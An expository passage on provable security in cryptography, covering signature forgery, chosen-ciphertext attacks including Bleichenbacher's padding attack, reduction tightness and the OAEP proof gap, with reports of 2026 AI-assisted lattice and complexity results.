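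We can reproduce the two RSA entries with the miniature key from earlier, which has modulus 527 and public exponent 7. For an existential forgery, we pick the signature first, say 2, and compute 2⁷ mod 527 = 128. This makes 2 a valid signature on the message 128, whether or not 128 means anything. For a selective forgery on the message 6, we ask the owner to sign 2 and 3, and get 349 and 334. Their product modulo 527 is 99, which is a valid signature on 6. Designers usually dealt with both problems by adding a long checksum to each message, so that very few numbers counted as messages.

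A break in one cell of the table is also a break in every cell below it and to its right. The strongest possible theorem therefore rules out a break in the bottom right cell. Under that theorem, an adversary who can have any messages signed, one after another, still cannot sign a single new one. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that this attack is realistic, because a notary public has to sign more or less any document that people bring in.

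### The paradox

Many cryptographers thought that no signature scheme could be proved secure against an adversary who can request signatures if the proof was a reduction from factoring. Rabin's scheme, where the signature on a message is one of its square roots modulo n, illustrates the problem. Rabin's reduction shows that forging signatures on chosen messages is as hard as factoring n, provided that the adversary can't ask the owner to sign anything. An adversary who can ask may square a random number modulo n and request a signature on the result. Half the time, the owner's answer lets the adversary factor n. Rabin's proof factors n in the same way, except that it gets the square root from a forging program instead of the owner.

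Rabin noticed this and suggested that the signer add a random pad to each message before signing it. This stops the attack, because the adversary can no longer get the root of a number it chose. But the reduction can't get such a root from a forger either, so the proof no longer works.

The argument seems to apply to every scheme. A proof that forging is as hard as factoring contains a method for factoring with a forger's help. An adversary who can request signatures could factor by following that method and sending the real signer the questions meant for the forger. Hugh Williams published this argument in 1980, and the 1988 paper adds that Rivest, one of its authors, had misled him.

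The argument fails because the real signer can't answer every query that the method sends to the forger. A forger that poses a serious threat works against a good share of all public keys, so a reduction can make up a public key and give it to the forger. The real signer signs only under one key, which the adversary did not choose.

To use this difference, the scheme needs two functions, f₀ and f₁, that each rearrange the same set of numbers. It must be hard to find a claw, meaning an x and a y with f₀(x) = f₁(y). In the version based on factoring, f₀(x) is x² mod n and f₁(y) is 4y² mod n, with sign adjustments to make the functions one-to-one. For n = 77, x = 9 and y = 1 form a claw, because 9² and 4 × 1² both equal 4 mod 77. Anyone who finds this claw can factor 77, because x − 2y = 7 and x + 2y = 11.

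To sign the bits 01 using a number r, the owner finds a t with f₀(f₁(t)) = r. Finding t requires the factors of n, but anyone can check it by computing f₀(f₁(t)). If the owner also used r to sign 10, the signature would be a u with f₁(f₀(u)) = r. Then f₁(t) and f₀(u) would form a claw, so the owner can safely use each r for only one signature.

The public key contains a single random number r, called the root. The owner uses it to sign a pair of new random numbers, uses each of those to sign another pair, and so on down a tree. The owner uses each number at the bottom to sign one message, with a second pair of functions that has its own modulus. A tree for about a million messages has 20 levels of branching. A signature consists of the 21 links from the root to the bottom, plus one for the message.

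A forged signature on a new message has to leave the owner's tree somewhere. If it leaves at a number the owner has already used, the forged signature and the owner's signature together contain a claw. If it leaves at an unused number, the forger has inverted one of the functions. Anyone who can do that can make a claw by computing f₁(y) for some y and then inverting f₀ on the result.

The reduction must also answer the forger's requests for signatures, and it can do so with half of the secret key. If it is trying to factor the second modulus, it has the factors of the first. It picks t before the number at the bottom of the tree is fixed, computes that number from t and the message, and then signs the number to attach it to the tree. If it is trying to factor the first modulus, it builds the whole tree from the bottom up and publishes the resulting root. In either case, the forger cannot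 tell the reduction's output from the real signer's.

An adversary who tries the same with the real signer fails. The signer's root is fixed, and each new signature is built from an unused number the signer picked at random, so the signature contains no claw. Goldwasser and colleagues could therefore prove that, if factoring is hard, their scheme resists existential forgery under adaptive attack.

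### Attacks on encryption by people who can ask for decryptions

The 1982 definition of secure encryption covers adversaries who only listen. In their survey *Non-Malleability*, Dwork and Naor show how the definition fails when the adversary also takes part. In their example, Alice and Bob want to toss a coin with a judge's help. Each sends the judge an encrypted bit, and the judge decrypts both and announces whether they differ. Bob sends his bit after Alice, but he can't read hers, so the result should be fair.

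With Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, Bob can control the result. Suppose the judge's key is n = 77 with y = 6, and Alice sends 54, an encryption of 1. Bob multiplies it by a random square, say 23, and gets 54 × 23 mod 77 = 10, which is another encryption of 1. If he multiplies 54 by 6 instead, he gets 16, an encryption of 0. He can therefore make his bit equal or opposite to Alice's without knowing either one. Dwork and Naor call an encryption scheme non-malleable if nobody can turn a ciphertext into a different ciphertext of a related message. Plain RSA is malleable too. In an example from Shoup's *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (1998), a bidder in a sealed auction multiplies a rival's ciphertext by (9/10)ᵉ, where e is the public exponent, and underbids the rival by exactly 10 percent.

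An attacker may also be able to have ciphertexts decrypted, which creates a counterpart to the signature paradox. Blum and Goldwasser's efficient scheme was secure against eavesdroppers if factoring was hard, but an attacker who could use the decryption machine could break it, and for the same mathematical reason.

Naor and Yung, in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* (1990), gave the first public-key scheme with a proof of security against such attacks. They too specified the adversary's power separately from what counts as a break. Their adversary can have any ciphertexts decrypted, but only until it receives the one it wants to read. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after someone who uses a machine while its owner is out at lunch. Naor and Yung kept the demanding test from 1982 for a break, in which the adversary only has to tell the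 encryptions of two messages apart.

In their scheme, the sender encrypts the message under two public keys and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The proof is a single message that relies on a random string in the receiver's public key. The receiver checks the proof before decrypting. Either private key is enough to decrypt, so a reduction can use one to answer the adversary's decryption requests while it uses the adversary to attack encryption under the other key. Without the proof, an adversary could encrypt different messages under the two keys and learn from the reply which private key the reduction was using.

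In *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, presented in 1991, Rackoff and Simon objected that the lunchtime limit was artificial. Attackers can get information about ciphertexts by behaving like ordinary users, both before and after they intercept a message. Rackoff and Simon therefore let the adversary keep requesting decryptions after it receives the target ciphertext. Their definition has to forbid only a request to decrypt the target itself, since no scheme could be secure against that request.

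With this change, the game has its modern form:

1. The challenger, who runs the game, generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary submits any ciphertexts it likes, one at a time, and the challenger decrypts them.
3. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length.
4. The challenger secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and gives the adversary the result, c\*.
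5. The adversary submits more ciphertexts, and the challenger decrypts any that are not identical to c\*.
6. The adversary guesses which message is in c\*, and wins if it is right.

A scheme is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack if no efficient adversary wins with probability more than negligibly above one half. Removing step 5 gives the game for Naor and Yung's lunchtime attack, and removing steps 2 and 5 gives the 1982 test. An adversary can win the full game against Goldwasser and Micali's scheme every time. If c\* is 54, the adversary multiplies it by 23, as Bob did, to get 10, then submits 10 for decryption and receives the bit.

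Rackoff and Simon's solution required senders to have keys from a trusted centre. Dolev, Dwork and Naor removed this requirement in *Non-Malleable Cryptography* (1991). The public key in their scheme consists of many pairs of encryption keys. For each message, the sender generates a new signature key, and the bits of its public half select one encryption key from each pair. The sender encrypts the message under every selected key, proves that the ciphertexts all contain the same message, and signs the result. An adversary who alters the ciphertext but keeps the signature key cannot sign the altered version. An adversary who substitutes another signature key must use at least one encryption key that the original sender did not use, and the original ciphertext does not help with that.

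Researchers later showed that non-malleability and indistinguishability are equivalent under this strongest attack, so a scheme that is secure in the game above also stops Bob and the dishonest bidder.

But the scheme was too slow to be practical. Shoup estimated that encrypting one short message would take trillions of operations on long numbers and produce gigabytes of ciphertext. Most designers had little reason to accept this, because few systems would decrypt a stranger's messages and send back the results.

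### A million error messages

Web servers did send back a small part of the result. Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) that this was enough for an attacker to read a message encrypted with SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic.

At the start of a connection, the browser picked a secret, padded it, encrypted it with the server's RSA key and sent it. A correctly padded message began with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 00 and then the secret. If the decrypted message did not have this format, the server sent an error message and closed the connection. An attacker therefore learned one bit from each attempt, namely whether the padding was valid.

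Suppose the attacker has recorded a ciphertext c that encrypts the padded message m. The attacker picks a number s and sends the server c × sᵉ mod n, which decrypts to m × s mod n. If the server accepts this ciphertext, the attacker knows that m × s mod n begins with 00 02 and so lies in a narrow, known range.

For example, the modulus might be 1,003 and valid messages might lie between 200 and 299. The recorded message m is valid, so it has 100 possible values. If the server also accepts it after multiplication by 11, then 11m must leave a remainder between 200 and 299 when divided by 1,003. Only the values from 201 to 209 and from 292 to 299 do this, which leaves 17 possibilities. Trying more multipliers narrows these down to one.

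Bleichenbacher expected an attack on a full-size key to use nearly all its queries on the first few successes. He estimated that only about one random number in 360,000 has valid padding. Once a single interval of candidates remains, the attacker can choose multipliers that are much more likely to succeed, and halving the interval takes only about 11 tries. For a 1,024-bit key, he expected the attack to take about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million. In his experiments with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. He ran these against his own simulation of a server, but Hal Finney checked three real SSL servers for him, and two revealed the information the attack needs.

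Even if a server sends the same error message every time, an attacker may be able to tell whether the padding was valid. If the server checks a signature only when the padding is valid, it takes longer to reject those messages, and the attacker can measure the delay.

Bleichenbacher remarked that people often considered weakness against chosen ciphertexts "only a theoretical weakness", because they imagined an attacker with a machine that returns complete decryptions. Shoup, writing later that year, conceded that the definition "might seem like overkill" and used the attack to argue that it was not. An adversary in the game sees every decryption in full, so a scheme that is secure in the game also remains secure when a server reveals only whether decryption succeeded, even if nobody foresaw the error message. Designers could have changed SSL to block this particular attack, but only if they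 had suspected the problem. Goldwasser, Micali and Po Tong had already pointed out in 1982 that learning whether a ciphertext is valid can be valuable.

RSA's padding standard soon moved to OAEP, which Mihir Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994 with a security proof in the random oracle model. The proof later turned out to have a gap. *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) notes that TLS 1.3, the current version of the web protocol, no longer uses RSA encryption to send keys.

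### How much to demand

Rogaway advises defining an object before defining what makes it secure, which applies to signatures as well as generators. A signature scheme is any set of algorithms for making keys, signing and verifying, including the schemes that Pollard broke. Rogaway also recommends working out what the adversary can do separately from what it is trying to achieve, and keeping the two visibly separate when the goal is complicated.

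For basic tools, Rogaway prefers simple, pessimistic definitions to complicated ones that might be more realistic. His example is the block cipher, a function such as AES that uses a secret key to scramble blocks of fixed length. In the usual definition, the adversary can have any blocks it likes encrypted, and it wins if it can tell the cipher from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. Few real attackers have this much access, but Rogaway defends the definition on the grounds that AES seems to satisfy it, designers can prove things from it, and nobody has shown that the natural weaker definitions are as useful.

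A clear definition also helps people find attacks. The US National Security Agency once released a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering at the same time, a goal that cryptographers had defined only around 2000. Rogaway broke the method in less than a day. He credits the definition, because he knew from it exactly what a successful attack had to do.

He warns that first attempts at a definition usually contain mistakes. One that he wrote with Bellare, for protocols that set up shared keys, barred the adversary from making further requests after it received the key it had to recognize. Rackoff found an application in which this restriction left users unprotected. Rackoff and Simon had removed much the same restriction from the lunchtime attack.

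The main objection to pessimistic definitions is that schemes that meet them need more computation. The perspective in Communications of the ACM advises designers to identify the kind of security that their application needs and not to use anything stronger. The extra computation was a good reason to ignore chosen-ciphertext security in 1991, but a much weaker one by 1998, when Ronald Cramer and Shoup published a provably secure scheme that needed only about twice as much computation as ElGamal encryption, a standard scheme without this protection. Designers who choose a weaker definition must also know everything that their system will reveal to an attacker, and the designers of SSL had overlooked what an error message revealed.

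A definition can also reject schemes that are harmless. Suppose we take a scheme that is secure in the full game and append to every ciphertext a bit that the receiver ignores. An adversary can flip that bit in c\*, submit the result as a different ciphertext and receive the message. The new scheme fails the definition completely, although it hides messages just as well as the old one unless a system relies on spotting repeated ciphertexts. We could forbid the adversary to submit harmless variants of c\*, but we would then have to define which variants are harmless, which would complicate the definition.

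## Writing the reduction and counting what it loses

After settling on a definition, a designer has to prove that the scheme meets it. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) divide such a proof into four parts: an exact description of the scheme, a definition of the adversary, an explicit assumption, and an argument that if any adversary succeeds, the assumption is false. They add that, ideally, the designer then tells users exactly what the theorem guarantees. Working out that guarantee takes some arithmetic, which theorists long left to their readers.

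### The parts of a reduction

The argument is usually a reduction, and most reductions follow the same steps:

1. **Assume an attacker.** Suppose some program wins the security game in time t with probability ε. Assume nothing about how it works.
2. **Build its world.** The attacker expects a public key and answers to its requests. Supply them without the secret key, in such a way that it cannot tell the difference from a real game.
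3. **Plant the problem.** Hide the instance we want to solve somewhere in that world, where the attacker is likely to work on it.
4. **Extract the answer.** Convert the attacker's win into a solution.
5. **Count.** Work out the time t′ and the probability ε′ with which the whole procedure solves the problem.

In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) describes the reduction as a wrapper around the attacker's program. He finds the term "provable security" somewhat misleading because nobody proves that the scheme is secure, so he sometimes uses "reductionist security" instead.

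Micali remarked that science wins whether or not someone breaks a scheme with a reduction from factoring. If nobody breaks it, people can communicate securely. If somebody does, the reduction turns the attack into a fast way to factor large numbers, which mathematicians have wanted for centuries. An attack on a scheme that has no reduction may show only that the scheme was bad. A break still harms the scheme's users, though, and science gains only if the attacker publishes.

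### Hashed RSA signatures

The easiest way to forge a plain RSA signature is to pick the signature first and then compute the message it signs. This stops working if the signer signs a hash of the message instead. A public hash function h turns the message m into a number below the modulus N, and the signature is the number whose e-th power modulo N is h(m), where e is the public exponent. A forger who starts from a signature would then have to find a message whose hash equals that signature's e-th power modulo N.

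Bellare and Rogaway proved in the random oracle model that forging these signatures is as hard as inverting RSA. In this model, the forger can learn a hash only by asking for it. The reduction answers these requests, so it can choose the hashes as long as they look random.

We can follow the proof with the miniature key from earlier, where N = 527 and e = 7. Suppose the reduction has to find the seventh root of 128 without the private exponent. (The answer is 2.) It gives the forger the public key and responds to requests as follows:

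- For most messages, it picks a random number r, say 3, and gives 3⁷ mod 527 = 79 as the hash. If the forger asks for a signature on that message, the reduction returns 3, which is valid.
- For one message, whose place in the sequence of requests it picks at random beforehand, it gives 128 as the hash. It cannot sign this message, so it gives up if the forger asks it to.

If the forger then forges a signature on the message with hash 128, that signature is the root the reduction was looking for.

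All the hashes are equally random, so the forger cannot distinguish the planted problem from the rest. If it makes q hash queries, its forgery uses the planted one with probability 1/q. The reduction's success probability ε′ is therefore about ε/q, and its running time t′ is t plus the time for about q RSA computations.

### What the loss costs

In the asymptotic statements of the 1980s, the factor q makes no difference. An efficient forger makes at most a polynomial number of hash queries, and a negligible probability multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. So the theorem is just that the signatures are secure if RSA is hard to invert.

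Bellare objects that people who build systems need numbers, such as the required key length and the amount of computation the scheme can withstand. He and Rogaway began to prove results that give the attacker's time and success probability explicitly, an approach known as concrete security.

Suppose that, for some key length, nobody can invert RSA with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰ in the time available. A forger can compute hashes on its own machines without contacting the signer, so we might allow it 2⁶⁰ of them. The theorem then guarantees only that the forger succeeds with probability at most 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. No known attack does this well, but the proof does not rule one out.

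In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the reduction without changing the scheme. His version plants the problem in many messages. For each planted message, it again picks a random r, say 3, but gives 128 × 79 mod 527 = 99 as the hash. A forger who signs this message returns 6, the seventh root of 99, and dividing by 3 gives 2. Each planted message gets a new r, so the hashes still look random.

If the forger may request s signatures, the reduction plants the problem in about one message in s. The chance that all s requests avoid the planted messages is about 0.37, and the chance that the forgery is on a planted message is 1/s. The loss is therefore about 2.7s instead of q. This is a big improvement because the forger can compute hashes itself but has to get signatures from the signer, so s is usually much smaller than q. The table compares the two reductions for a forger with 2⁶⁰ hashes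 and 2³⁰ (about a billion) signatures.

| Reduction | Loss | Limit on forgery if the limit on inverting RSA is 2⁻⁸⁰ | Limit on inverting RSA needed to keep forgery below 2⁻⁸⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Rogaway | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ |
| Coron | about 2³¹·⁴ | about 2⁻⁴⁸·⁶ | about 2⁻¹¹¹·⁴ |

Coron's limit on forgery is about one in 400 trillion. The signatures are the same in both rows, and only the proof is different.

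Designers can also change a scheme to get a better proof. In PSS, another signature scheme by Bellare and Rogaway, the signer adds random bits to each message before hashing it. The reduction chooses these bits when it signs, so the forger has almost certainly not requested the resulting hash before, and the reduction can set it to a number whose root it already has. It can then build the problem into every hash the forger requests, and loses almost nothing.

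Cryptographers call such a reduction tight, meaning that it loses little success probability and adds little running time. Rabin's reduction, which needs two calls to the attacker's program on average, is also tight. Bellare explains that with a looser reduction, designers need longer keys for the same guarantee, which makes the scheme slower.

Concrete bounds can also tell users when to change keys. The CBC MAC is a way to authenticate messages with a block cipher. The sender encrypts the first block, combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and so on, then attaches the final output to the message as a tag. Bellare gives a bound for a forger who has seen the tags of q messages of n blocks each. Its chance of forging a tag on a new message is at most

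δ + (3q²n² + 1)/2ˡ,

where l is the block length in bits and δ is the chance of telling the cipher from a random function. After about a million messages of 16 blocks, the second term is about 1 in 22,000 for DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks. For a cipher with 128-bit blocks, it is about 1 in 4 × 10²³.

Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot found an attack on the CBC MAC that works after about 2^(l/2) messages, or 4 billion for DES. For short messages, the proof's bound stops guaranteeing anything at about the same number, so neither the attack nor the proof can improve much. Bellare recommends looking for the best attack even when a proof exists, because the attack shows whether the proof could be stronger.

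### A theorem that guarantees nothing

Koblitz and Menezes warn that a correct proof can lose so much in the reduction that its guarantee is meaningless at the parameter sizes people use. They found this by working out what the security theorem for the Blum-Blum-Shub generator implied at recommended parameters.

Suppose the generator produces ten million bits and a distinguisher has an advantage of 0.01. The hybrid argument turns the distinguisher into a predictor with an edge of 0.01/10,000,000, or one in a billion, on a single bit. The reduction to factoring has to amplify this edge by majority vote, which takes about a billion squared, or 10¹⁸, runs.

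In 2009, researchers factored a 768-bit number with roughly 10²⁰ operations. For a modulus of that size, the reduction therefore beats the known method of factoring only if the distinguisher takes fewer than about 100 operations. No distinguisher can read ten million bits that quickly, so the theorem doesn't rule out any attack that looks at the whole output. Other losses in the reduction weaken the result further.

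A longer modulus restores the guarantee. Factoring a 3,072-bit number takes an estimated 2¹²⁸ operations, so by the same rough count the theorem would rule out distinguishers that take up to about 2⁶⁸ operations. But each squaring would take about 16 times as long as with 768 bits.

Defenders of loose proofs reply that such proofs still exclude structural flaws, which are design mistakes an attacker can exploit at any key length. The generator that multiplies by one constant and adds another had such a flaw, and so did the knapsack scheme. A reduction from a hard problem would have excluded both flaws, even with a large polynomial loss, because an attack would then have solved the hard problem efficiently at large enough sizes.

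This is a good reply, and Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs rule out some categories of attack and let testers concentrate on the others. However, the reply supports the design, not any particular key length. Someone who uses the generator with a 768-bit modulus is still judging its security by the best known attack, as Diffie and Hellman did in 1976, whether or not a theorem exists.

### What makes an assumption good

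Even a tight reduction is only as useful as its assumption. In the extreme case, a designer could assume that the scheme itself is secure. The proof would take one line and give users no new reason to trust the scheme.

A good assumption is therefore independent of the scheme, and simple enough for people with no interest in the scheme to attack it. It also helps if the problem is old and many people have tried to solve it. Factoring does well on all these counts. The assumption that nobody can efficiently factor the product of two large random primes takes one sentence to state, and anyone who doubts it can try to factor a published number. The knapsack scheme assumed that nobody could find the easy list behind a disguised one. That assumption was as new as the scheme, depended on how the scheme disguised its lists, and lasted about four years.

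Bellare noted in 1999 that attackers had broken many protocols, but nobody had convincingly broken good basic tools such as DES and the RSA function. He considered designing these tools more an art than a science. A few of them can support many protocols, so reductions let cryptanalysts concentrate on those few.

None of this proves that a problem is hard. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that mathematicians have proved essentially no problem hard in the way that cryptography needs. As of December 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP. Even a proof that they differ would not be enough, because it would concern only the hardest cases, as NP-completeness does. Security proofs for public-key encryption and signatures therefore still depend on the assumption that certain problems are hard.

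Assumptions can also survive an apparent refutation. In the summer of 2026, a paper proposed an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems, whose hardness many newer schemes rely on. By August 15, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). They ruled out the algorithm itself, so repairing the paper's proof could not rescue it.

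In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that, roughly, deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes time exponential in the number of its variables. All results that depend on the hypothesis lost their support. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no different from exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so the refutation changes nothing for formulas of practical size.

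### The lattice results of November 2026

A month later, researchers had to reassess an assumption that millions of people depend on. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so NIST has standardized replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

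Both standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem is to solve linear equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and we work modulo 17. An exact equation would be 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 13, but the public key gives the result as 14. Two exact equations are usually enough to find the secret. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient method for finding it.

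The coefficients take up a lot of space, so the standards use structured lattices, in which the first row of a block determines the rest. For example, moving each number in the row (4, 7, 1, 9) one place to the right and bringing the last one to the front with its sign changed gives the next row, (−9, 4, 7, 1). A 256-by-256 block then needs 256 numbers instead of 65,536. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks don't use this structure and work as if structured lattices were as hard as unstructured ones.

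On November 30, the AI company Anthropic released four papers whose results an unreleased version of its Claude model had found. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. Several members of a panel of cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier, and the panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. For blocks of size n, and a fixed number of blocks, the running time is roughly

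n^(c log₂ n) = 2^(c (log₂ n)²)

for some constant c. If n doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent grows from 64c to 81c, an increase of about a quarter. With an attack that takes exponential time, the exponent would double. Longer blocks therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

At the sizes people use, the constant c matters more. For n = 256, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ operations if c is 1, which might be feasible, but 2¹⁰²⁴ if c is 16. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. The new attack also gains its advantage as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security.

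The three companion papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which the NIST standards do not use. Anthropic also found no better way to attack mainstream lattice schemes with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that the company concluded it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

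Others had already used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis against structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which Smart prompted ChatGPT to write, derives an attack for ordinary computers, but it too has no advantage at any practical size.

CIRG expects researchers to improve Anthropic's attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on December 3 that it was still confident in its standards. CIRG recommends continuing to adopt them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both.

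Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues for using hash functions more, because lattices contain patterns, which AI is very good at finding. He has a stake in this, since he runs a company whose technology relies on hash functions, but the new attack does exploit this kind of structure. Hash functions can't replace ML-KEM, though, because nobody knows how to build strong public-key encryption from them alone.

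*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in cryptography should rest on surviving rigorous scrutiny, not on the absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded an encryption company. To judge how much scrutiny a problem has survived, cryptographers need to know about failed attacks, which researchers seldom publish. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to disclose which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

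In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had independently found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies had said three days earlier that such discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

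The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. A reduction from one of the weakened problems is still a correct theorem, but it guarantees less than its users thought. Cryptographers outside the companies and governments involved cannot yet tell which reductions are affected.

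## Checking a security proof: how proven schemes have failed

A scheme with a security proof can fail even if the problem behind it stays hard. The proof may contain a mistake, the definition may be too weak, or the model may leave out something a real attacker can see or use. Koblitz and Menezes list ten incorrect proofs for practically important schemes. Seven appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's leading conferences, where reviewers work to tight deadlines and rarely read the appendices that contain the proofs.

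### A gap in the proof: OAEP

OAEP converts a trapdoor function such as RSA into an encryption scheme. It replaced the padding that Bleichenbacher attacked in the RSA standard. Bellare and Rogaway's 1994 proof led most cryptographers to believe that, in the random oracle model, OAEP resisted adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks whenever the trapdoor function was hard to invert.

The scheme uses two public hash functions, G and H. Write ⊕ for the exclusive-or of two strings. To encrypt a message:

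1. The sender adds some zeros to the end of the message and picks a random string r.
2. The sender computes s = (message and zeros) ⊕ G(r).
3. The sender computes t = r ⊕ H(s).
4. The sender applies the trapdoor function to s followed by t.

The receiver inverts the function to get s and t, computes r = t ⊕ H(s), and recovers the message and its zeros as s ⊕ G(r). If the zeros are missing, the receiver rejects the ciphertext.

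For example, suppose the message is 10, padded with two zeros to make 1000, and r is 101. If G(101) = 0111, then s = 1000 ⊕ 0111 = 1111. If H(1111) = 011, then t = 101 ⊕ 011 = 110.

The zeros were supposed to make decryption requests useless to an attacker. It seems that nobody could produce a ciphertext with the zeros in place without asking for G(r) and H(s), except by luck. Anyone who has asked for both can already work out the message. A reduction has access to all the attacker's hash queries, so it can answer decryption requests without the private key. It tries every pair of queries and rejects the ciphertext if no pair produces it.

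In 2001, Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, pointed out that the attacker is not the only one who asks for hashes. Whoever encrypted the target message asked for G(r) too, and the attacker may be able to reuse that value without knowing it. Suppose the example above is the target, and the attacker has learned that s is 1111. It flips the second bit to get 1011 and asks for H(1011), which is, say, 100. It then changes t to

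110 ⊕ 011 ⊕ 100 = 001.

The receiver computes 001 ⊕ 100 = 101, which is the original r, and then 1011 ⊕ 0111 = 1100. The zeros are in place, so the receiver returns the message 11. The attacker flips the second bit back to get the secret message, 10. The attacker never queried G, so the reduction would have rejected a ciphertext that the real receiver decrypts.

To carry this out, the attacker has to find s and change t inside the trapdoor function. Some functions that are hard to invert might allow both. Shoup described one that would leave s readable and scramble only t, while letting anyone flip chosen bits of t without learning t. Nobody knows whether such a function exists, but Shoup proved that the usual type of reduction, which treats the attacker and the function as black boxes, cannot show that OAEP is secure for every function that is hard to invert.

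The mistake was hard to see because cryptographers had used one name for two properties. The 1994 paper correctly proved that OAEP had a property called plaintext awareness, and asserted without proof that this was enough for security. A 1998 paper gave the same name to a stronger property and correctly proved that the stronger property was enough, but nobody had proved that OAEP had it. The 1994 argument works for lunchtime attacks, in which decryption requests stop before the target ciphertext arrives. A careful checker would have repeated the argument from the moment the attacker receives the target, and asked at each step who else had queried the hash functions.

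The standard survived because RSA does not leave s readable. In *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues proved that OAEP is secure if nobody can recover even s. For RSA, recovering s is about as hard as recovering both s and t, because anyone with a program that finds s can run it on related ciphertexts and combine the answers to find t. Shoup had already proved RSA-OAEP secure for public exponent 3, using an algorithm that Coppersmith had presented as a reason to avoid that exponent. Shoup concluded that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

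The repaired theorem is also loose. If the attacker makes 2⁶⁰ queries to each hash function, the reduction may need 2¹²⁰ RSA computations, which would take longer than factoring a 3,072-bit modulus. Shoup proposed a variant, OAEP+, that replaces the zeros with a hash of r and the message. An attacker who changes the message must then query the hash function for a new value, so the original idea for the proof works.

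Other flawed proofs have hidden real attacks. Koblitz and Menezes describe a way to check many RSA signatures at once. The verifier multiplies the signatures together, raises the product to the public exponent and compares the result with the product of the messages' hashes. The proof relied on an unstated assumption that all the messages were different. If the exponent is 3, an attacker who has a genuine signature s on a message M can choose another message M′ and submit a batch containing M with the signature s × h(M′) and three copies of M′, each with the "signature" 1. Both sides of the comparison gain the factor h(M′)³, so the batch passes although the key's owner never signed M′.

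### Definitions that were missing or too weak

By the 1990s, cryptographers had defined secrecy for shared-key encryption and unforgeability for the tags that authenticate messages. Rogaway recalls that people who wanted both secrecy and authenticity used both encryption and tags. Until about 2000, nobody noticed that the combination needed its own definition.

Some combinations of a secure cipher and a secure tag are insecure. Suppose the sender encrypts a message and attaches a tag computed from the message itself. The CBC MAC always gives the same tag for the same message, so an eavesdropper can tell when the sender repeats a message. An unforgeable tag can even reveal part of the message, since it stays unforgeable if we append the message's first bit to it. The sender can avoid these leaks by computing the tag from the ciphertext instead, with a separate key.

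Rogaway's definition of authenticated encryption measures an attacker in two contests. Every encryption includes a nonce, a number that the sender never uses twice.

- **Privacy.** The attacker chooses nonces and messages. It receives either real ciphertexts or random strings of the same length, and has to tell which.
- **Authenticity.** The attacker again has messages of its choice encrypted. It wins if it produces a ciphertext that the receiver accepts and that the sender did not make.

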